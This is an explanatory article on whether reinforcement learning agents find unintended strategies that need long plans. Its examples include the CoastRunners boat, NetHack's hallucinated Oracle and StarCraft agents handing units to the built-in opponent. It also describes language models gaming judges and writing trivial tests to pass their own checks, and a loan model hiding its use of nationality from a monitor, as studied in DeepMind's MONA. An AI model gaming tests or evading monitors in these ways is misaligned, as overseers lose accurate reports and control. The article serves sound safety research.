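# Can reinforcement learning agents discover unintended strategies that need long plans, physics exploits and risk management?

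## What does the claim say, and what would count as evidence for it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation and chooses an action. The environment, which is everything the agent acts on, responds with a new situation and a number called the reward. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more frequent. Researchers have used this method to train programs to play Go, poker and StarCraft, to control plasma in fusion reactors and to improve the reasoning of language models. They have also repeatedly found that agents collect reward in ways their designers did not want. A common, stronger claim is that if an unwanted strategy earns the most reward, agents will learn it, even when it requires a long plan, exact timing, exploiting the physics and avoiding crashes.

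The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score and a good race would go together. The trained agent instead steered into an isolated lagoon and circled there, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Its score was on average 20 percent above that of human players, and higher than a boat can get by completing the course normally.

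Some terms are easiest to fix on this example. The environment is the whole game, including the rule that makes targets reappear. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it picks an action in each situation. The return is the total reward from one play-through, or episode, and later rewards usually count for less. A number between 0 and 1, the discount factor γ, multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future:

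G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a target the boat hits 100 steps from now adds about 37 percent of its reward to the return. This discounting favours a nearby loop over a distant finish line, although in CoastRunners the loop also scored higher without discounting.

The agent was not told about the lagoon. It found it through exploration, which means trying actions whose results it did not yet know. Training then had to identify which of the boat's earlier turns had helped it knock down a target some time later. This problem, called credit assignment, gets harder as the gap between action and reward grows. In the game Pokémon Red, an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns a significant reward such as a badge (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Finds A Way*).

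Designers often bridge such gaps with a shaping reward, an extra reward for intermediate progress. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best. The points came with the game and were not added by OpenAI, but they served the same purpose and had a common defect. Because the targets reappeared, the boat could earn points on every circle. One safe form of shaping makes the extra reward depend only on the change in some measure of position. The boat would then lose by going back whatever it gained by moving forward, so a closed circle would earn nothing (leaving discounting aside). Dharna and colleagues add that with a slightly different layout, or no lagoon, the agent would probably not have learned to circle, so nobody could have found the problem by reading the scoring rule alone.

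### A weak claim and a strong one

The boat example supports the weak claim that reinforcement learning sometimes finds unintended strategies that are hard to carry out. One well-documented case is enough to show that. The strong claim is that training will find whichever strategy earns the most reward, intended or not. Dharna and colleagues come close to this claim when they conclude that a system able to achieve its goal outside the intended sandbox "will do so". Krakovna and colleagues write more cautiously that a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution that a poorer algorithm would miss.

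The strong claim is appealing partly because it treats three different facts as one. Whether a strategy has the highest return depends on the reward and the environment, not on training. Whether training can reach that strategy also depends on the algorithm, the initial policy and how the agent explores. Whether training did reach it has to be checked for each run. In CoastRunners, training led the boat to circle in a lagoon, which scored higher than racing normally, but OpenAI did not show that circling was the highest-scoring strategy. If a higher-scoring strategy exists, this result is a counterexample to the strong claim as well as the best-known illustration of the weak one.

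Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, separated these facts by experiment. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a second language model's judgment of its answers as the only reward. Some judges of this sort accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Lyu and colleagues took 14 such patterns and measured how often each judge accepted each one. They also used a short round of preliminary training to plant the patterns in the model's own answers at low, varying rates. They then calculated each pattern's exposure by multiplying how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it.

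A loophole took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first to do so was the one with the highest exposure. The loophole that the judge accepted most readily, and which therefore earned the most reward per use, came first in only 6. Reward per use mattered more later. In several runs, a loophole with a higher acceptance rate overtook the first one, but this could happen only while the model was still producing it. In one run, the model had already stopped producing the higher-reward loophole, and the lower-reward one stayed.

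The runs without planting are at least as informative. In these, the model produced one of the 14 patterns in just 19 of 174,760 answers. Lyu and colleagues ran three controls with no planted patterns against the judge that was easiest to fool, which accepted one of the patterns about 90 percent of the time. The model could solve the problems honestly only about one time in six, so cheating would have earned far more reward, yet no loophole became established in 300 training steps. The tricks were one line long and the model was tiny, so the numbers will not carry over to boats or aircraft, but the results are enough to refute the strong claim in its universal form. It remains open how far a qualified version holds, and for which kinds of strategy.

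Whether an agent finds a loophole also depends on the algorithm. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent in the dungeon game NetHack that triggered the check for reaching a certain character by hallucinating that character. Earlier algorithms had missed this loophole in the same environment.

Theory offers less support for the strong claim than one might expect. Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the highest return. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objects that these theorems assume a kind of exhaustive exploration that real agents do not do, since an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself. This objection does not depend on Turner's larger and more disputed thesis that trained agents will not in general come to value reward for its own sake.

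Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 cases by 2020, and Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes, most of them new accounts from the researchers involved. Both collections are good evidence for the weak claim, but neither can show how often agents find unintended strategies, because training runs in which the agent misses a loophole produce no anecdotes. A study that also counts the settings without reward hacking is better evidence. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, cite one such study, in which Pan and colleagues built flawed rewards by hand for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. The flawed rewards in the other four may still be harmful, because hacking can start suddenly after the flawed reward and the real goal have improved together for a long time.

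### Unintended, or only unexpected

An unintended strategy is behaviour that earns reward in a way the designers did not want or foresee. Researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming when it exploits a flaw in the task as written. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. A loophole is the feature that allows the behaviour to earn reward.

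A loophole can lie in the reward or in the rest of the environment, and Dharna and colleagues report an example of each from one set of StarCraft II battles. The loophole in the reward appeared when the designers rewarded agents for damage to enemy units, including their shields. One of the game's races has shields that grow back, so the agents learned to hold off killing its units, let the shields recover and shoot them down again. In other experiments, without shaping rewards, the agents' returns were rising and the researchers assumed that the agents were learning to fight. But the agents had learned to walk their units out of the zone in which they had control. The game's built-in opponent program, which is fairly competent, then took over the units and did the fighting. This loophole lay in the software that transferred control, not in the reward for success in battle.

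The fix usually shows whether the flaw was in the reward or the environment, since designers change one or the other. Dharna and colleagues admit that the distinction is fuzzy. The StarCraft researchers stopped the handover by changing how the boundary worked, but they could have penalised it instead, and the same behaviour would then have been classed as a reward flaw. The distinction is still worth keeping, because an agent that exploits errors in a physics simulator may be pursuing a sensible reward.

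Other surprises involve no flaw. DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes how the company's Go program learned first from thousands of expert games and then by playing against versions of itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Move 37 of the second game was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line of the board, which Go players learn to play only on the third or fourth. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalled that Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

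Nobody foresaw Move 37, but it was the kind of move AlphaGo's designers wanted. They wanted AlphaGo to win and rewarded it for winning, and the move helped it win under the ordinary rules of Go. The move's rarity doesn't show that it exploited a loophole either. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game was given the same probability, 1 in 10,000, and it helped him win that game.

Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 at one end of a spectrum. Near the other end they put a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm turned the red block over instead of stacking it. They say that no objective test divides the two ends. A workable substitute is to ask whether the designers would want to patch out the behaviour after seeing it. OpenAI's designers would have, but DeepMind's would not have wanted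 to patch out Move 37. Cases like AlphaGo are therefore useful evidence about whether training can discover deep plans, but not about whether it discovers loopholes.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse and colleagues gave the idea of a flawed reward its first formal definition. Write J(π) for the value of a policy π, meaning the return it earns on average. Let J₁ be the value under one reward function, say the one the designers wrote down, and J₂ the value under another, say the one that captures what they really want. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies Π, if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

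J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the written reward but lowers the true one. In CoastRunners, π finishes the race and π′ circles in the lagoon. If no such pair exists, the reward functions are unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher written reward never lowers the true reward.

The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. Suppose the designer rewards the robot one point each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, but forgets the kitchen. That omission is safe in the sense that no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the written reward but lower on the true one. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, although the true values are 1 and 2.

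Safe omissions are very rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that if Π contains every policy, including those that choose actions partly at random, then two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them values all policies equally. If Π is finite, an imperfect but unhackable reward always exists, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later pointed out.

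*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats the definition as canonical but particularly strict. A single pair of policies is enough to make a reward hackable, however obscure the policies are and however unlikely training is to find them, so nearly every imperfect reward is hackable. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about the path that training takes, and they say that agents cannot be relied on to find an optimal policy. The fact that a particular reward is hackable is therefore almost no evidence about whether an agent will hack it. The theorem shows that there is misbehaviour that earns more reward, but the strong claim also requires training to find it.

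*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* carries the definition over to flawed environments. The reward now stays fixed, and what differs is the transition model, the rule that determines which situation follows from each action. Let T be the true rule and T′ the simulator's version of it. The pair is exploitable if there are policies π and π′ with

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π),

so that π′ looks better in the simulator and does worse in reality. For a game, which has no reality behind it, the physics that the designers believed they had built can stand in for T. Such inversions, too, are essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. A finite list of policies helps less than it does with rewards, because the conditions that guarantee a safe imperfect reward do not guarantee a safe imperfect simulator.

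### Three demands and four questions

The common claim is that reinforcement learning agents can discover unintended strategies that are hard to carry out, for any of three reasons. Some strategies need many steps, and the early ones may earn no reward or even reduce it. Some exploit the way bodies move and collide, or a simulator's errors in modeling this, often with exact timing. Others require managing risk, because the actions that earn extra reward come close to causing a disaster, such as flying into the ground. An agent may handle one of these difficulties and fail at another, so a case that shows exact timing should not count as evidence of long planning.

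1. Was the behaviour unintended?
2. Did it out-earn the intended behaviour?
3. How long did the agent act before any reward?
4. How costly was a slip?

The second question matters because agents do fall into unintended habits that earn little reward. Dharna and colleagues describe a Minecraft agent that learned to trigger the reward for making a crafting table without actually making one. Because it had no real table, it could not go on to make the tools that would have earned much more. The agent failed to find the highest-reward strategy, so it would be wrong to count this case as evidence that agents are good at seeking reward.

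For the CoastRunners boat, the answer to the first two questions is yes. The circling was unintended, and it scored higher than racing. The game is an easy case for the other two questions. Targets line the route, so reward comes early and often, and training could presumably build up the circle one target at a time. Mistakes also did little harm, since the boat could burn and crash and still beat human scores. The boat did have to time its circling in the lagoon, but a fair test of the common claim needs agents that go much longer without reward, and environments where one mistake ends the episode.

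## How can trial and error produce a plan of many steps?

The CoastRunners boat never had to wait long for its next points. A harder case would be an agent that can choose between two routes. The intended route gives 10 points after 20 steps, and an unintended route gives 14 points after 60 steps, with no reward in between. Credit assignment is hard on the longer route because the final reward doesn't show which of the 60 steps mattered. Several training methods can use that reward to change what the agent does at the first step. All of them require the agent to have reached the reward at least once, which is a separate and often harder problem.

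### Passing value back one step at a time

Many algorithms learn a value function V(s), an estimate of the return that the agent will collect from situation s onward. That return consists of the next reward plus the discounted return from the situation that follows, so the true values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here r is the next reward, s′ is the next situation, and E is the average over the possible actions under the policy and their possible outcomes. If the agent always takes the best action a, the equation becomes V*(s) = maxₐ E[r + γV*(s′)].

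With this equation, a program can judge a step without waiting for the end of the episode. Temporal-difference learning does so after every step, by moving the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards a new one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The rule follows directly from the Bellman equation, as *Correcting Momentum in Temporal Difference Learning* (2021) shows. Researchers call this bootstrapping because the program uses one estimate to correct another.

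Suppose the program keeps its values in a table, starts them all at zero, and uses α = 1 and γ = 0.99. The first time the agent completes the long route, only the value of the situation where the reward arrived changes, from 0 to 14. The second time, the value of the situation one step earlier rises to 0.99 × 14, or 13.86. Each later success updates the situation one step further back, so the start of the route gets its value, 7.66, on the 61st success. Every situation on the route then has a slightly higher value than the one before it. An agent that moves to whichever next situation has the highest value will walk all 60 steps, even though there is no reward nearby for most of the way.

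Multi-step returns speed this up. The program adds up the actual rewards over n steps before it falls back on an estimate:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

With n = 10, the start of the long route gets its value on the seventh success instead of the 61st. If n is longer than the route, one success is enough. But long returns are noisy because they include the luck of every later action, while short ones are affected by any errors in the value estimates. Many algorithms therefore blend returns of different lengths, using a setting λ that *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes as a balance between noise and bias.

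### Crediting a whole episode at once

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The agent plays an episode, and training then changes the parameters θ of its network in the direction

Σₜ Gₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ|sₜ)

where Gₜ is the return from step t onward. The rest of the expression is the change that would make the chosen action aₜ more likely in situation sₜ. A high return therefore makes every action before it more likely, including the first, and one success is enough to start the process.

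The method is crude because it also credits actions that didn't help. If the agent dithered for five steps before setting off, the dithering gets credit too. Only a comparison over many episodes removes that credit, because the agent dithers about as often when it fails as when it succeeds. Most systems reduce the number of episodes needed by subtracting a value estimate from the return, so that training reinforces only results that were better than expected. *TD or not TD* (2018) describes the usual combination, called actor-critic, in which the policy is the actor and the value estimate is the critic. Credit assignment is still difficult, and *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats rare, end-of-task rewards as a fundamental bottleneck in training language models to act over many steps.

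### Long plans without planning

None of these methods requires the agent to represent its plan, though a large network may develop some internal representation of where it is heading. The CoastRunners boat's policy only had to choose an action for the current situation, over and over, and training adjusted those choices until they took the boat in a circle around the lagoon. Training favours actions that lead to later reward, so the finished policy behaves as if it had looked ahead. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call this "foresight-via-optimization" in a blog post also titled *MONA*.

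An agent that searches with a model can find a plan it has never carried out, provided that the model contains whatever makes the plan work. AlphaGo, for example, had a policy network but also used the rules of Go as a model to try out continuations before each move. A planner whose model is the designers' idea of a game's physics would never find a bug in the actual physics. A trial-and-error agent acts in the actual environment, bugs included, so it can learn to use a bug without having any concept of it. However, it must first hit on the behaviour, or most of it, by acting.

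OpenAI Five, a team of five networks that played the battle game Dota 2 at professional level, learned long plans from short-range training. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) reports that the system learned to play hour-long games although training sent corrections back through the networks' memory over only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play. The system also received rewards during the game, for kills and destroyed towers, so training did not have to link early actions directly to a result an hour later.

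### How the discount factor picks the route

Once the agent has tried both routes and has accurate value estimates, the discount factor determines which one it takes. The reward and the environment are the same in every row of this table.

| γ | Intended route: 10γ²⁰ | Unintended route: 14γ⁶⁰ | Rough look-ahead: 1/(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8.18 | 7.66 | 100 steps |
| 0.9916 | 8.45 | 8.45 | 119 steps |
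| 0.995 | 9.05 | 10.36 | 200 steps |

The middle row is the break-even point. Setting 10γ²⁰ equal to 14γ⁶⁰ gives γ⁴⁰ = 10/14, so γ = (10/14)^(1/40), or about 0.9916. Above that value, the unintended route replaces the intended one as the best policy. Designers often choose γ to keep training stable, and may not notice that raising it by half a percentage point has made a loophole worthwhile.

How often the agent makes a decision matters as much. If it held each action for two steps, the intended route would take 10 decisions and the unintended route 30. At γ = 0.99, the unintended route would then have the higher discounted return, 10.36 compared with 9.04.

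The last column gives a common rule of thumb for how far ahead an agent looks. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), so a reward of 1 per step forever is worth as much as 1/(1−γ) steps of that reward without discounting. The measure is rough. At γ = 0.99 the look-ahead is 100 steps, yet the 60-step plan loses because the competing plan's reward comes sooner. Rewards more than 100 steps away also still count. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a stricter measure, the effective horizon, which is the number of steps that covers all but a chosen fraction ε of the total weight. It equals log ε / log γ, rounded up, which is 299 steps for γ = 0.99 and ε = 5 percent.

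OpenAI Five used a discount factor of γ = 1 − 1/6300, which gives a look-ahead of 6,300 steps, or about 14 minutes at its rate of play. A game lasts 40 minutes on average.

A high discount factor does not help an agent that has not yet found the distant reward. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) models a similar choice, with a reward of 1 at one end of a line and a larger reward R at the other, d steps away. An agent that has seen both rewards will leave the smaller one for the larger one if γᵈR is greater than 1. Until it has seen the larger one, it keeps heading for the smaller one at any γ, except when it makes random exploratory moves.

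### Stepping stones

Designers rarely leave an agent to face 60 empty steps. With shaping rewards along the way, credit has to travel only a few steps at a time. The safe form of shaping, which pays only for changes in position, has an exact formula. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where φ is any fixed score for situations, such as closeness to the finish. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this form leaves the best policy unchanged, as *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) recounts. The reason is that the payments along a route cancel, except for a term at the start and a term at the end. If φ is zero wherever an episode can end, every route from the same start receives the same extra total, −φ(s₀).

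This guarantee also preserves loopholes. In the example with γ = 0.995, the unintended route would still win by about 1.3 points after safe shaping, and the agent would learn it faster if φ rose along that route.

A curriculum presents easier versions of a task first. A designer could start the agent five steps from the 14-point reward, wait until it succeeds reliably, and then move the starting point back by five steps. At each stage, the agent has to learn only the five new steps because it already has accurate values for the rest of the route. This divides a 60-step plan into twelve small problems.

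In self-play, an agent faces opponents that get harder to beat as it improves. A short, simple attack beats a weak early opponent. Because the opponent is a copy of the agent, it then learns to counter that attack, and the next improvement has to be a little more elaborate. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, this kind of contest eventually led to exploits of the simulator's physics. OpenAI Five trained against current and past versions of itself for 180 days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that early in training it favoured large group fights over accumulating resources for later, and fell far behind if the enemy avoided fights at the start. Later it avoided fights when it was behind and gathered resources instead. Even then, it used up resources and slow-recharging abilities more readily than human players, who tend to save them in case a better moment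 comes.

### Cutting the flow of credit

If late rewards produce long plans by passing credit back to earlier steps, blocking that credit should block the plans. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, tested this on multi-step reward hacking, which it defines as an unintended strategy with a high return that needs at least two steps, none of which is sufficient alone.

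MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training reinforces each action only for its own immediate reward, as if γ were 0. An agent trained in this way could be useless at anything that takes preparation, so an overseer adds a reward for actions that look promising for the future. The agent then learns the policy

π(s) = argmaxₐ [r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)]

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. The overseer has to judge the action without seeing how things turn out.

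The study used three environments. Two had only two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from Google. In these two, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether reward from the later step also reinforced the earlier one.

In the coding environment, the model wrote ten tests for a Python problem and then wrote a program to solve it. A frozen copy of the model graded the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model had learned to write tests that a trivial program could pass. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. Later in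 training, it wrote programs that returned a constant. Its programs earned high measured reward but did badly on separate tests that Farquhar and colleagues had held back. Across ten runs of each method, the MONA-trained model earned less measured reward but did better on the held-back tests.

In the loan environment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues wanted decisions that ignored nationality, and a monitor penalised summaries that referred to it. They generated the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4.

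The model given ordinary training scored well above 0.4 and incurred almost no penalties. English applicants were marked for rejection in the data, and the model had learned to describe them in a more doubtful tone than Welsh applicants and to use that tone in its decision. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on an application and kept the old answer, the model's score fell sharply. The MONA-trained model scored about 0.4 with or without this change.

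A follow-up test on the loan runs showed a one-step hack developing into a two-step strategy, though nobody had designed the first to lead to the second. Farquhar and colleagues gave the summaries to a frozen model that had never trained on the task. Early in ordinary training, the frozen model decided almost as well from the slanted summaries as the trained model did, so the hack needed only a pessimistic summary and a normal reaction to it. Later the trained model did better than the frozen one, because its way of writing summaries and its way of reading them had adapted to each other.

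The third environment, Camera Dropbox, allows much longer plans, of up to 50 steps. An agent moves around a 4 by 4 grid and can push two boxes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. But the agent earns 1 point for each box, minus 0.01 per step, so it can earn more by using one box to block the camera's view and then pushing both into the hole.

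Here Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of steps over which credit could flow, from 1 to 50. For approval they used the value function of a policy that does the task as intended. With a short horizon, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. As the horizon grew, it switched to blocking the camera, first from the positions where doing so took the fewest steps. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent switched only at longer horizons. This is the study's best evidence for the mechanism, because the length of the plan the agent learned depended on how far credit could flow.

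These results, however, came from value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation to every situation in an environment whose rules the program already has. They show which plan is best at each horizon, but not whether an agent would find that plan by trial and error. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also trained neural networks with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the data they released, ordinary training ended with the agent blocking the camera 91.5 percent of the time and doing the task as intended 7.7 percent of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent.

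MONA also makes the agent less likely to try the trick in the first place, which could have explained the result without any change in credit assignment. To rule this out, Farquhar and colleagues started some runs from a policy that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed this behavior in about as many steps as the agent needed to learn the task from scratch.

Blocking credit works only if the approval does not itself depend on later outcomes. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish each episode and used the result as the approval for the summary, and the hidden use of nationality returned.

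### What MONA costs, and what critics found

MONA lowers the measured reward almost by definition, since it does not maximise the total. That was worth accepting in these environments because the measured reward was wrong. The study does not include a task with a correct reward, so it provides little evidence of how much performance MONA would lose on one. Farquhar and colleagues expect a real loss, because an agent cannot learn a plan whose value its overseer fails to recognise. They think AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to reach with MONA, and they do not recommend the method for current systems.

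Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview with one of the study's lead researchers, questioned the Go example because strong players took Move 37 seriously once they saw it, and an overseer only has to judge moves, not invent them. Filan proposed training a Go program on a good amateur's approval and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur, which would help show how much playing strength this kind of training gives up.

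The interview also covers a case in which a longer horizon makes an agent worse. One path gives rewards of roughly 1, then −10, then 100. The other gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that counts only the first reward picks the better path by luck. An agent that counts two rewards compares −9 with 9 and picks the worse path, and one that counts all three picks the better path again. Such cases kept Farquhar and colleagues from proving in general that a shorter horizon rules out long reward hacks, since the first step of a hack may happen to look good in the short term.

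Filan's sharpest objection was that, in the coding environment, MONA would have given the model no reason to prefer thorough tests if the grader had scored correctness alone. Ten copies of a trivial test are just as correct as ten thorough tests. Lindner agreed that the grader probably favoured thorough tests a little, although its instructions mentioned only correctness, and argued that a human overseer would do the same. The objection weakens the claim that MONA by itself leads to good tests, but not the finding that matters here, that credit from the later step led to bad ones, since both methods used the same grader.

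Lindner also conceded that nobody would build a coding agent this way. The model's instructions told it to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. In their blog post, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say they "jumped through a lot of hoops" to make reward hacking appear and be easy to observe. The experiments therefore show that ordinary training can produce multi-step exploits, but not how often it does so when nobody has set up the conditions for it.

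Heath comes closest to an independent replication, though only for Camera Dropbox. Heath reran the released code for the value-iteration results but took the PPO percentages from the original data. Heath's new experiments replaced the ideal overseer with simple learned ones. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and an agent that rarely succeeds at anything has little opportunity to cheat. It therefore remains untested whether MONA still works with an imperfect, learned overseer and full-length training.

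Farquhar and colleagues also describe an environment in which ordinary training missed the plan with the higher reward. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, each with a private price limit, and each was certain to have the higher limit in exactly half of them. They could have taken turns winning for a penny. During training they tried to coordinate, for example by hinting at their limits in messages or encoding them in an opening bid, and their rewards jumped when they succeeded. Yet training did not make this more profitable behaviour last, and the agents settled into bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the learning setup was the cause, since two agents were changing at once and the episodes were much longer.

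## What multi-step loopholes have agents found in games?

The MONA experiments show that training can produce multi-step exploits in environments built to reward them. Games are a harder test, because designers made them for human players and most researchers who train agents on them want good play. Many loopholes that agents find in games are short. For example, Dharna and colleagues recount that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters for points. Exploits that need several different steps in the right order are more informative, and the best-documented one also comes from NetHack.

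### NetHack: hallucinating the goal

NetHack generates a new dungeon for every game, and a player whose character dies has to start over. In the Oracle task, an agent earns a reward of 50 for standing next to the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down, and nothing for anything else. To get there, it has to explore each level for a way down, fight or escape monsters and avoid starving. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) reports that no earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

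Their method, also called Motif, adds a second reward that comes from a language model. NetHack displays short messages such as "You find a hidden door." The language model, Llama 2, compared about 500,000 pairs of these messages and picked the one in each pair that suggested better play. Klissarov and colleagues trained a small network to predict its preferences, and used the network's output as extra reward:

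r = 0.1 × r_message + 10 × r_task

The agent received much less reward for a message each time that message reappeared in the same episode, so the agent could not rely on repeats. It trained with PPO, the policy-gradient algorithm that Farquhar and colleagues also used.

With both rewards, the agent completed the task in about 30 percent of episodes. (Dharna and colleagues put the figure at 40 percent, but the original paper gives 30.) When Klissarov and colleagues looked at how it succeeded, they found that it almost never left the first level. It had learned this sequence instead:

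1. Stay alive on the first level, for thousands of turns if necessary, until a monster called a yellow mold appears.
2. Kill the yellow mold.
3. Eat its corpse immediately. The corpse contains a hallucinogen, and while the character hallucinates, the game draws each monster as a random other creature.
4. Find another monster and stand next to it without attacking.
5. Wait until the game happens to draw that monster as the Oracle.

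The program that checked for success only tested whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent's symbol, so a hallucinated Oracle counted.

The last step is less dangerous than it looks because the agent presses Enter, which redraws the hallucinations without letting any game time pass, so the monster never gets to attack. D'Oro's post, *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, describes the agent as trying to survive beside the monster. A reader objected that NetHack has about 385 kinds of monster. At one random appearance per turn, a 30 percent chance of seeing the Oracle would take about 137 turns, since 1 − (384/385)¹³⁷ ≈ 0.30, and a beginner's character would not live that long next to most monsters. One of the paper's two lead authors then looked more closely and found that the agent was pressing Enter.

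The agent had therefore found a second loophole inside the first. This makes the case weaker evidence of risk management, because the agent removed the danger at the end instead of handling it. It still had to survive the long wait for a yellow mold, since dying would have ended the episode with no task reward.

The behaviour was plainly unintended, and it probably earned more on average than the intended route. Both routes earn 50 points, so the one that succeeds more often earns more. Klissarov and colleagues built a corrected version of the task in which success doesn't count while the agent is hallucinating. Motif still learned to reach the real Oracle, but succeeded less often.

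#### Why earlier methods missed it

The agent found the exploit only when Klissarov and colleagues added the task reward and the message reward together, an effect they call "misalignment by composition". An agent trained on the task reward alone never learned anything useful, and one trained on the message reward alone played sensibly but never found the Oracle. Three methods that reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations also made no meaningful progress. According to Dharna and colleagues, the Motif researchers suspected that the language model's reward had made the search more powerful and so exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game. The agent found the Oracle much more consistently with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than with the 13- or 7-billion-parameter versions, which fits this explanation.

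The messages with the highest reward, listed in the paper's appendix, include several about killing small monsters and the game's prompt to eat a corpse, such as "There is a sewer rat corpse here; eat it?" The extra reward therefore probably encouraged something close to steps 2 and 3 before the agent had ever seen an Oracle. An agent that kills monsters and eats their corpses will sooner or later eat a yellow mold. After that, training only has to link the last few steps to the 50 points.

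The exploit disappeared when Klissarov and colleagues reworded the prompt they gave Llama 2. The new prompt asked for almost the same judgement, but the resulting agent went down through the dungeon to the real Oracle. The task, its reward and the loophole were unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that training finds whichever strategy earns the most reward, because a slight difference in the intermediate rewards determined which of two 50-point strategies the agent learned.

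In the standard NetHack interface for agents, the "eat" action fails for most of the items an agent carries. Klissarov and colleagues fixed this, which leaves some doubt about how natural the exploit was. The agent ate the yellow mold right after killing it, so the exploit may not have depended on the fix, but they did not test this.

Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) left the loophole open in a later paper, *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*. They used the original version of the Oracle task because they considered it a difficult problem with rare rewards however the agent solves it. Their system uses a language model to label messages as helpful or unhelpful while the agent is training. It performed well on the task, while an agent with only the task reward failed completely in two billion steps. An agent can succeed in this version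 by finding either the real Oracle or a hallucinated one, so the score measures exploration more than skill at NetHack.

### Q*bert: extra lives and a scoring bug

In the arcade game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms to change their colour while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play it and seven other Atari games, using only the game score to measure success. The paper describes two unusual strategies for Q*bert.

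In one loophole, the agent collected some points and then stopped trying to finish the level. It let an enemy come right up to it, then jumped off the edge of the pyramid. The enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so it could repeat this over and over.

This trick needs good timing and the sacrifice of something valuable. It also depended on Chrabaszcz and colleagues letting each episode continue after the agent lost a life, which they did specifically so that it could learn strategies that span several lives. If the first death had ended the episode, the agent could never have used the extra life, and jumping off the edge would have been a mistake.

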